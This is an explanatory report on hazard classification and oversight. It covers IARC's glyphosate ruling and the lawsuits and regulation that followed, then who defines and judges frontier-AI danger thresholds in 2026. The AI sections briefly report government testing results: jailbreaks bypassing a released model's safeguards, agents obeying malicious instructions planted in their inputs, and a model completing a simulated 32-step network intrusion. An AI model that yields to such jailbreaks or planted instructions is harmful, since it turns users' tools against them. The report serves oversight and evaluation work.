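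## IARC and glyphosate: a hazard classification without regulatory power

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC is a testing-only body, but others acted on its classification. California put glyphosate on a warning list, and American lawsuits cost Roundup's maker billions of dollars. Most regulators, however, concluded that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer.

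### How IARC classifies a substance

IARC bases its classifications on existing studies and runs no experiments for them. It invites a working group of outside scientists to Lyon, France, to judge the studies over about a week. Cattley, De Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin*, report that the group for those three pesticides had 22 members from 12 countries. Companies may send observers, who don't vote. IARC (2026) asks for studies that are, or soon will be, in the openly available scientific literature, so outsiders can check the evidence.

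The group judges three kinds of evidence separately. Human studies compare cancer rates in people with different exposures, such as farmers who did and didn't spray a pesticide. In animal studies, rats or mice receive the substance for most of their lives. Mechanistic studies look for effects typical of carcinogens, such as damage to DNA. Evidence in people is "sufficient" if the group is convinced that the substance causes cancer, and "limited" if a link is credible but chance or bias could explain it. IARC's rules then combine the three judgments into one classification.

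| Group | Meaning | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient in people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Limited in people, sufficient in animals |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Inadequate in people, sufficient in animals |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Too weak to decide |

Atrazine also qualified for Group 2A, but through a different combination of limited evidence in people and strong mechanistic evidence, according to AIHA's *IARC* (2025). IARC no longer has a group for substances it considers safe. In 2019 it dropped its "probably not carcinogenic" group, which had only ever contained one chemical.

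### Processed meat and tobacco

IARC's groups rank how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not how dangerous it is. In October 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which already included tobacco. Some newspapers reported that bacon was as dangerous as smoking, although IARC had concluded only that both cause cancer.

IARC estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18 percent. If 40 in 1,000 people would otherwise get the disease, about 47 would get it on that diet. Smokers, by contrast, get lung cancer at roughly 15 to 30 times the rate of nonsmokers. IARC cited estimates at the time of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat, and about a million from tobacco.

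IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether something can cause harm. Risk is how likely and how severe the harm is at real exposures. Asbestos in a sealed drum is as much a hazard as asbestos dust in a workshop, but it poses far less risk. Similarly, a test may show that an AI model can help someone make a weapon without showing how likely anyone is to use it that way.

People also misread the word "probably" in Group 2A. It describes how confident the scientists are that a substance can cause cancer, not the chance that a person who uses it will get the disease.

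### Opposite conclusions about one herbicide

In March 2015 an IARC working group of 17 scientists found limited evidence in people that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The group also found sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals and strong evidence that it damages DNA. IARC's *Glyphosate Monograph now available* (2015) described the scientists as independent experts who had reviewed all the relevant public literature.

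That November, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. Experts from all participating member states except Sweden agreed. In May 2016, a joint pesticide panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency found glyphosate "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans from exposure through the diet", as quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Contradicting IARC, World Health Organization says glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer* (2016).

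The WHO therefore seemed to have contradicted itself. IARC and the WHO now coordinate their work and announcements under a written procedure, which IARC's *Update on the Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026) revised. When IARC classified the sweetener aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2023, a WHO food panel announced on the same day that the usual intake limit was still safe.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a test-and-approve agency for pesticides. It also approves their labels, and it weighs economic and social costs and benefits as well as health. In 1985 it called glyphosate a possible carcinogen because of kidney tumors in mice. It reversed that judgment in 1991 and reaffirmed the reversal in 2017, 2019 and 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the health findings in the 2020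 decision, partly because the EPA had not followed its own cancer guidelines. The court did not find that glyphosate causes cancer, and Roundup stayed on sale.

### Why the scientists disagreed

Scientists at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) asked nearly the same question about glyphosate as IARC's and reached a different answer. ECHA classifies chemical hazards for the EU without regard to exposure, and it decided in 2017 and 2022 that the evidence didn't justify calling glyphosate a carcinogen. EFSA's 2015 conclusion was also about hazard. So the common explanation of the dispute, that IARC assessed hazard and the regulators assessed risk, doesn't fit either EU agency. It is true of the joint UN panel, which considered only exposure through food, whereas much of IARC's human evidence came from people who sprayed the herbicide.

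IARC and the regulators also used different studies. Regulators require companies to submit safety tests that follow standard protocols, and many never appear in a journal. IARC used company tests only where enough detail was already public. In a 2019 comparison of the evidence on DNA damage, Charles Benbrook found that the EPA had relied mostly on unpublished company tests, 99 percent of which found no damage. IARC had relied mostly on published studies, 70 percent of which found some. Benbrook has been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, Roundup's maker, but the imbalance is too large to ignore. Neither set of studies was neutral, because companies benefit when tests find no harm and journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect.

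Many of the published studies tested commercial weedkillers, while regulators concentrated on pure glyphosate. Roundup also contains ingredients that help the glyphosate penetrate leaves, and some of these are more toxic to cells than glyphosate. In the EU, EFSA assesses the active ingredient and one representative product, and national authorities assess the other products. In 2023, EFSA found no critical concerns but noted missing information about the toxicity of one ingredient in the representative product. Farmers are exposed to the whole mixture, so IARC's inclusion of studies on commercial products is closer to actual use, but it makes it harder to tell which ingredient caused an effect.

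The choice of statistical test mattered too. In a 1993 company study, groups of 50 male mice received no glyphosate or a daily dose of 100, 300 or 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Four mice on the highest dose developed a cancer of the blood vessels, and none in the other groups did.

A pairwise test compares one treated group with the untreated one. If glyphosate had no effect, the chance that all four cancers would fall in the treated half of those 100 mice is about 6 percent, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff for significance. A trend test uses all four groups to see whether cancers become more common as the dose rises. The chance that all four cancers would fall in the highest-dose group out of 200 mice is about 0.4 percent, so the same result is significant under the trend test but not under the pairwise test.

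IARC relied on trend tests. The EPA and EFSA put more weight on pairwise tests, on whether other studies had found the same tumor, and on how often untreated mice in past experiments had developed it. But under the EPA's guidelines, a significant result on either kind of test is enough to reject chance as the explanation, which was one of the appeals court's concerns.

The regulators had good reason for caution. Each study examines many organs in both sexes, and 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. The highest dose was also 2,000 times the EU's acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. The size of the dose matters a great deal for estimating risk but less for deciding whether a hazard exists.

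### Studies of people who spray it

The largest study of glyphosate and cancer in people came out too late for IARC to consider. The Agricultural Health Study, funded by the US government, followed licensed pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina. Its 2018 report covered 54,251 people, of whom 44,932 had used glyphosate. Those in the top quarter of exposure had 0.87 times the rate of non-Hodgkin lymphoma of people who had never used it (95 percent confidence interval, 0.64 to 1.20). The top quarter had 2.44 times the rate of acute myeloid leukemia, but with so few cases that the interval ran from 0.94 to 6.32.

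Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's working group, had helped run this study and knew in 2015 that its unpublished data showed no link with lymphoma. In 2017, Reuters reported his testimony that the data would have made IARC's classification less likely. IARC's rule against unpublished evidence prevents companies from relying on data nobody else can check, but in this case it also excluded the largest human study available.

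More than a third of the study's participants did not complete a follow-up questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate their later exposure. Random errors in those estimates would tend to hide a real effect.

In 2019 Luoping Zhang and colleagues combined the new results with five earlier studies, using the most heavily exposed people in each. They found a 41 percent higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma (95 percent confidence interval, 13 to 75 percent). All five earlier studies asked people with and without cancer about their past pesticide use. Patients may search their memories harder than healthy people, which can create a link where none exists. Critics also objected that using only the highest exposures could exaggerate the result.

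The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an increase in risk of 13 to 20 percent fits both confidence intervals. The findings are not independent, though, since Zhang's analysis includes the Agricultural Health Study. About 2 in 100 Americans get non-Hodgkin lymphoma in their lifetime. If Zhang's estimate is right, heavy use of glyphosate would raise that to about 2.8 in 100. That is a serious risk for a farmer, but it is weak evidence about the risk to people who eat traces of glyphosate in bread.

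### California's warning list

California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals on a state list. The state must also list certain substances that IARC has classified as carcinogens, so officials added glyphosate in July 2017 without making their own scientific judgment. They had about as little choice as the Massachusetts officials who must follow a boiler inspector's report. State law had effectively given IARC's classification regulatory force in California.

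Monsanto argued that California could not hand this power to a foreign body, but a state appeals court upheld the listing in 2018. Federal courts then blocked the warning, though glyphosate stayed on the list. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that making companies print the warning would violate their right to free speech because its claim was scientifically controversial. The court also rejected alternative wording from the state that mentioned both IARC's and the EPA's conclusions.

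### Juries and the Supreme Court

Thousands of Americans with non-Hodgkin lymphoma sued Monsanto after IARC's classification. Juries had to decide whether Roundup had caused a particular plaintiff's cancer, which IARC had not assessed. They also saw internal emails about Monsanto's efforts to influence research. The first three trials ended in very large awards, which judges later reduced.

| Plaintiff | Verdict | Jury's award | Final award |
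|---|---|---|---|
| Dewayne Johnson | 2018 | $289 million | $20.5 million |
| Edwin Hardeman | 2019 | $80 million | $25 million |
| Alva and Alberta Pilliod | 2019 | $2.06 billion | $87 million |

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, agreed in 2020 to pay up to $10.9 billion to settle most of the claims, without admitting wrongdoing. It won most of the trials that followed, but tens of thousands of claims remained. In February 2026 it proposed another settlement worth up to $7.25 billion.

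One of the remaining cases reached the Supreme Court. John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years, and a Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because its label carried no cancer warning. On June 25, 2026, the Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto. Federal law bars states from imposing pesticide labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. The Court held that a state jury could not penalize Monsanto for leaving out a warning, because the company had to use the label the EPA had approved.

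Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. She objected that the majority had put national uniformity ahead of consumer protection, according to News From The States. Before the decision, experts had said a ruling for the company could greatly narrow its liability in the pending cases, WPLN reported. The ruling covers claims about missing warnings, but an earlier Supreme Court decision leaves room for other claims, such as those alleging that a pesticide's design is defective.

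The Court ruled that the EPA's judgment about the label prevails over a jury's, without deciding whether glyphosate causes cancer. The decision protects a company from having to satisfy a different jury in every state, but it also removes a check on the EPA if the agency has misjudged the evidence.

### The votes in Europe

IARC's classification also turned a routine EU renewal into a long political dispute. In 2016 the European Commission failed to get a qualified majority of member states to back renewal, so it extended the existing approval for 18 months while ECHA studied the cancer evidence. More than a million people signed a petition for a ban.

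In November 2017 a committee of EU member states deadlocked over renewing glyphosate's approval for five years. The appeal committee then approved the renewal with the votes of 18 of the 28 states, which had 65.7 percent of the EU's population, just above the required 65 percent. Germany's vote decided the outcome. Its agriculture minister voted in favor even though the environment minister opposed the renewal.

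In 2023 EU member states deadlocked in both committees, with France and Germany among those abstaining. The existing approval was about to expire, so the Commission renewed it for ten years on its own authority. Agir pour l'Environnement, the campaign group that published *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026), has challenged the renewal in the EU's General Court, which had not ruled by the end of October 2026.

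### Charges of bias

Each side accuses the other of letting people with a stake in the outcome influence the science. Christopher Portier, a statistician and nonvoting adviser to IARC's 2015 working group, began paid work for lawyers suing Monsanto soon afterward. Reuters compared a draft of the group's chapter on animal studies with the final version and reported that IARC had removed findings that glyphosate did not cause tumors, according to The Scientist's *WHO Cherry-Picked Data on Pesticide, Investigation Finds*. IARC replied that drafts normally change as members discuss them. It said that many of the disputed passages drew on a review co-written by a Monsanto employee, and that the review gave too little data for the group to check it.

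The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, also objects to "positional conflicts", in which working group members may judge questions they have already published on. This is a real problem, but excluding everyone who has studied a chemical would leave few people qualified to assess it.

The evidence against Monsanto is more direct. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a widely cited review that found glyphosate safe for people. According to California Insider, a Monsanto employee suggested in a 2015 email that the company could save money on a new review by writing it itself, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review that way.

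The journal retracted that review in late 2025. The reasons Nestle (2026) lists include doubts about which parts Monsanto's employees wrote and possible undisclosed payments to the authors. *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) asked for the retraction to be reversed. An EPA spokesman said the agency had reviewed more than 6,000 studies and would not rely on the retracted paper in its new assessment, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

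Monsanto also paid for a set of 2016 papers in which four expert panels disputed IARC's conclusion. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Four expert panels say data don’t support IARC’s classification of glyphosate* (2016) publicized them as independent. The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group that campaigns against pesticides, points out that a Monsanto employee had extensively edited one manuscript, despite a disclosure statement to the contrary. The journal's publisher issued an expression of concern but refused to retract the papers.

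Germany's risk assessment institute prepared the first draft of the EU's 2015 glyphosate assessment. A study for members of the European Parliament found that about half of the draft's chapters on published health research matched text from the companies' application. The institute called this normal practice, but the overlap made it hard to tell which judgments were the regulator's own.

These episodes give good reason to distrust certain papers and to demand more openness, but they don't settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. Monsanto did not fund the Agricultural Health Study, which found no link with lymphoma, and the evidence of tumors in mice came from a company's own experiment, not from plaintiffs' lawyers. Honest scientists could reach either conclusion, depending on which studies they trusted most.

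Like the National Bureau of Standards in the battery additive case, IARC came under political attack even though it had no regulatory power. A US House committee held a hearing on its methods in 2018. In March 2026 the Genetic Literacy Project (2026) republished a report that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was cutting ties with IARC without a public announcement.

### New reviews in 2026

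The EU reconsidered the cancer question after the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian laboratory, published a new rat study in 2025. Rats exposed to glyphosate from before birth to age two developed more leukemia and other tumors, even at the EU's acceptable daily intake. Bayer dismissed the findings and criticized the institute's methods, according to EHN's *New study links common weed killer glyphosate to several cancers*. Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* reports that on September 8, 2026, ECHA's committee concluded that the study did not justify changing glyphosate's classification.

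In the United States, the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), part of NIH, began its own review. Its scientists planned to rate the strength of the cancer evidence, as IARC does, but later dropped that step, according to NIEHS's *Protocol Development*. They released three analyses in November. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) reports that the analyses found strong evidence in animals, and links to blood and lymphatic cancers in human studies that were somewhat inconsistent. In *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026), an epidemiologist who blogs as Health Nerd replied that the analyses contain no new data and give little support for a link.

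The NIH belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had helped represent people suing Monsanto before he took office. In September the department agreed to supply the EPA with research on glyphosate. The EPA will still make the decision, according to *EPA and HHS Expand Scientific Review of Glyphosate* (Martin, 2026).

Britain has postponed its decision on whether to renew glyphosate's approval. On December 3 its pesticide regulator, HSE, opened a 60-day consultation and extended the current approval to December 29, 2027, according to HSE's *Public consultation opens on the renewal assessment of glyphosate in Great Britain* (2026).

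*Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs* (Berrington de González, Masten and colleagues, 2024) did not recommend a new evaluation of glyphosate in 2025 to 2029, because the existing evidence did not appear to support a change. Glyphosate is also not on the agenda of the meetings that IARC has announced through October 2027. The EPA expects to finish its updated risk assessment in early 2027 (Neeley, 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*). After the Durnell ruling, that assessment will have more influence over whether Roundup carries a cancer warning in the United States than any decision by IARC or a jury.

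## Who judges AI capability lines: developers, government institutes and the EU

The developer of a frontier AI model usually defines what would make the model dangerous, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model fits the definition. Monsanto, by contrast, had no vote when IARC classified glyphosate. Governments have added testing institutes, disclosure laws and, in the EU, a regulator that can restrict a model, but the companies' own procedures served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

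### Developers' own frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a safety policy for their most advanced models. Three of the most detailed come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability lines, High and Critical, for each of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

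OpenAI starts with automated tests and chooses in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a line. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which weighs them with other evidence, including how reliable the tests were. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the line, or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the decision. That same person appoints the group's members and can act without its advice. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision.

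It is unclear who now does the work that supports this panel. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains.

At Anthropic, internal experts write a risk report every three to six months. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the report is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. Both bodies must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

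One of Anthropic's lines concerns the automation of AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the line as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main cause. If developers normally tripled both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined gain would be ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Even if Anthropic could measure that gain accurately, it would still have to judge how much of it came from automation rather than from extra staff or computers.

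If Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed this line, it must bring in an outside reviewer when the public version of the risk report omits important information. The trust can request a review at other times, and it approves the choice of reviewer. The reviewer sees an almost complete report and can publish disagreements, but can't stop a release.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. The worry is reasonable, but acting on it makes Anthropic's safeguards depend partly on its view of its competitors. Anthropic thinks it would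 probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. The company also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn it before a model reaches those levels. If a model reaches an alert threshold, staff examine it more closely and may change the threshold if they find that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Changing the threshold makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but the people who change it work for the company that wants to release the model. Google's internal governance bodies decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The company acknowledges in the framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective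 analysis".

All three companies may take competitors into account. Google DeepMind considers whether similar models are already available with few safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than that developer and finds that overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully. The FDA would not accept the sale of a similar drug as a reason to approve a dangerous one. Withholding a model does achieve less when anyone can get an equivalent elsewhere, but each company judges for itself whether a competitor's model is equivalent.

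In 2026, OpenAI applied its framework to a Critical model for the first time. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical line for cyberattacks. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra had reached the line and that new safeguards made the model safe enough to release. It announced the release two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had said it would have government agencies and outside groups test the model, but it made both findings itself.

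The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused some of the work and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, but continued smaller-scale training. Whether this met the requirement depends on when the safeguards counted as specified, which was also OpenAI's decision. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised to revise the framework.

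### Government institutes that test by agreement

Two government institutes check some of the developers' results. The American one, CAISI, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It had no statute of its own when Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) urged Congress to make it permanent. The British one, AISI, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. Both depend on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models, and neither can use its test results to forbid a release. (Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency makes a separate finding about a model's cyber capability.)

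In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute's early reports show that such access can require little of a developer. In November 2024 it reported that publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had already released the model and did not have to withdraw it. The institute also tested OpenAI's o1 before release, so OpenAI could have used the results in its decision. But the institute published its report on December 18, 13 days after the full model went on sale, too late for the public to use it to question the decision before the release.

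CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose developer publishes the weights. In September 2025 it reported how three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek compared with American models on 19 sets of tests. In one test, the models acted as agents, carrying out tasks for a user, and the material they worked with contained planted malicious instructions. Agents using one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

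CAISI's report ranked the models but set no maximum acceptable failure rate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, drew the political conclusion that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements could support a warning to businesses that use DeepSeek, but they don't show that the model gives an attacker enough help to cross a capability line.

AISI's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, came closer to that question. AISI built a simulated company network and gave the model a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over. It estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

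Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. If the attempts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 65 percent. AISI also noted that its network had no active defenders, so it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. AISI did not decide whether the model had crossed a capability line or whether Anthropic should release it. Anthropic had already restricted the model to selected organizations.

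### The EU's power to classify and restrict models

Under the EU AI Act, a public authority can classify a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" even if its developer disagrees. Systemic risk means that the model's abilities or wide use could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if the model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Engineers can estimate this number by multiplying the model's parameters (its weights) by the pieces of text it trains on, and then by six. For an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text, the total is

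6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴,

which is below the line. With 200 billion parameters and the same text, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The calculation is simple, but it measures how much work went into the model rather than what the model can do. A smaller model trained with better methods might be more dangerous.

The Act lets the European Commission correct for models that the computing threshold wrongly includes or misses. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold based on criteria such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that may qualify or that poses a specific risk,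 but the Commission decides. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation.

Developers can sell a designated model without approval, but they must test it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter write their own frameworks, including the levels of risk they will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The Act's computing threshold determines which models need special attention, but developers propose many of the capability lines for particular dangers.

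The Commission has had power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal or recall. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

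Unlike the EMA and EFSA, the AI Office is part of the institution that acts on its assessments, the Commission. National governments advise through a board but don't vote on each model, so they can't deadlock as they did over lecanemab and modified maize. But having one institution both assess and decide may make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a lenient decision reflects the technical evidence or a wish to avoid a dispute with the United States. Publishing the AI Office's evaluations separately from the Commission's decisions would help.

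The procedure resembles American car regulation more than drug approval, because the developer can sell first and the regulator can order a recall later.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks and which capability lines they use. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

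The state doesn't approve the framework or the model. But a company that breaks its own published framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company can change its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore lets a company write its own promises and makes some of them enforceable. This gives a cautious company some reason to promise less, since an ambitious commitment creates more legal risk than a vague one.

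Developers have begun to write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets California's law and the EU code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework for its broader internal practices. The two frameworks can cover different dangers. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

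Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. Some of the report's many contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the emergency office. The report acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Without that capacity, the state can more easily check whether a company published the required documents than whether its conclusions are right.

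New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court might then have had to judge whether a model was too dangerous, though no agency would have approved it in advance. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Developers will have to publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

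The table shows who does each of the four jobs under these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Sets the line | Measures the model | Judges whether it has crossed | Acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks | Developer | Developer, sometimes with outside testers | Company experts and executives | Chief executive or other internal decision-makers; the board can reverse OpenAI's decisions |
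| CAISI and AISI | Neither institute sets a binding line | The institute, usually with the developer's agreement | The institute reports results; the developer makes the finding | Developer |
| EU AI Act | Legislators set the computing threshold; developers propose lines for particular dangers | Developer; the AI Office can run its own evaluation | Commission, which scientists can alert | Developer at first; the Commission can restrict or recall the model |
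| California's SB 53 | Developer, in a published framework | Developer, sometimes with outside testers | Developer | Developer; the state can seek penalties for broken promises or false statements |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer, in a published framework | Developer | Developer | Developer; the state can seek penalties for violations |

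## The United States in 2026: from voluntary testing to government clearance

In the spring of 2026, American officials could test an unreleased AI model only if its developer agreed. By mid-July the federal government had forced two Anthropic models offline, held back one from OpenAI and then cleared all three, although Congress had passed no law giving anyone the job of approving models.

The change began in April, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later said Anthropic's chief executive had "got everyone really worried". He conceded that "there was some truth to it", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

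### Executive Order 14409

On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for testing models' cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Pentagon acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks.

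The director has the most important role, but the order's wording leaves its scope somewhat unclear. After telling the departments to determine the threshold, the order gives "such a determination" to the director, who must consult several other officials. The phrase could mean choosing the threshold, finding that a particular model is above it, or, as critics of the order read it, both.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model was covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" that would receive the model early. The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Some news reports described the 30 days as coming before public release.

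On paper, the NSA director sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. Government staff measure the model, although the order doesn't specify which agency runs the tests. The order gives nobody in government the fourth job, acting on the result. A developer can decline to share a covered model, or share it and then release it regardless of the test results. The order therefore makes the NSA a testing-only body.

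The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out several weaknesses in this plan. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. Federal computer systems holding sensitive details about the models would also become an attractive target for hackers. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not count as covered.

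The order's section on frontier models does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but it does not rule out blocking a release. Another section preserves departments' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one ten days later.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on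 the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The department had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to certain customers in China. This letter was broader than any earlier one.

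The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate rule covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That rule does not obviously justify cutting off users in Canada, and an Anthropic customer with employees there sued the government on June 23.

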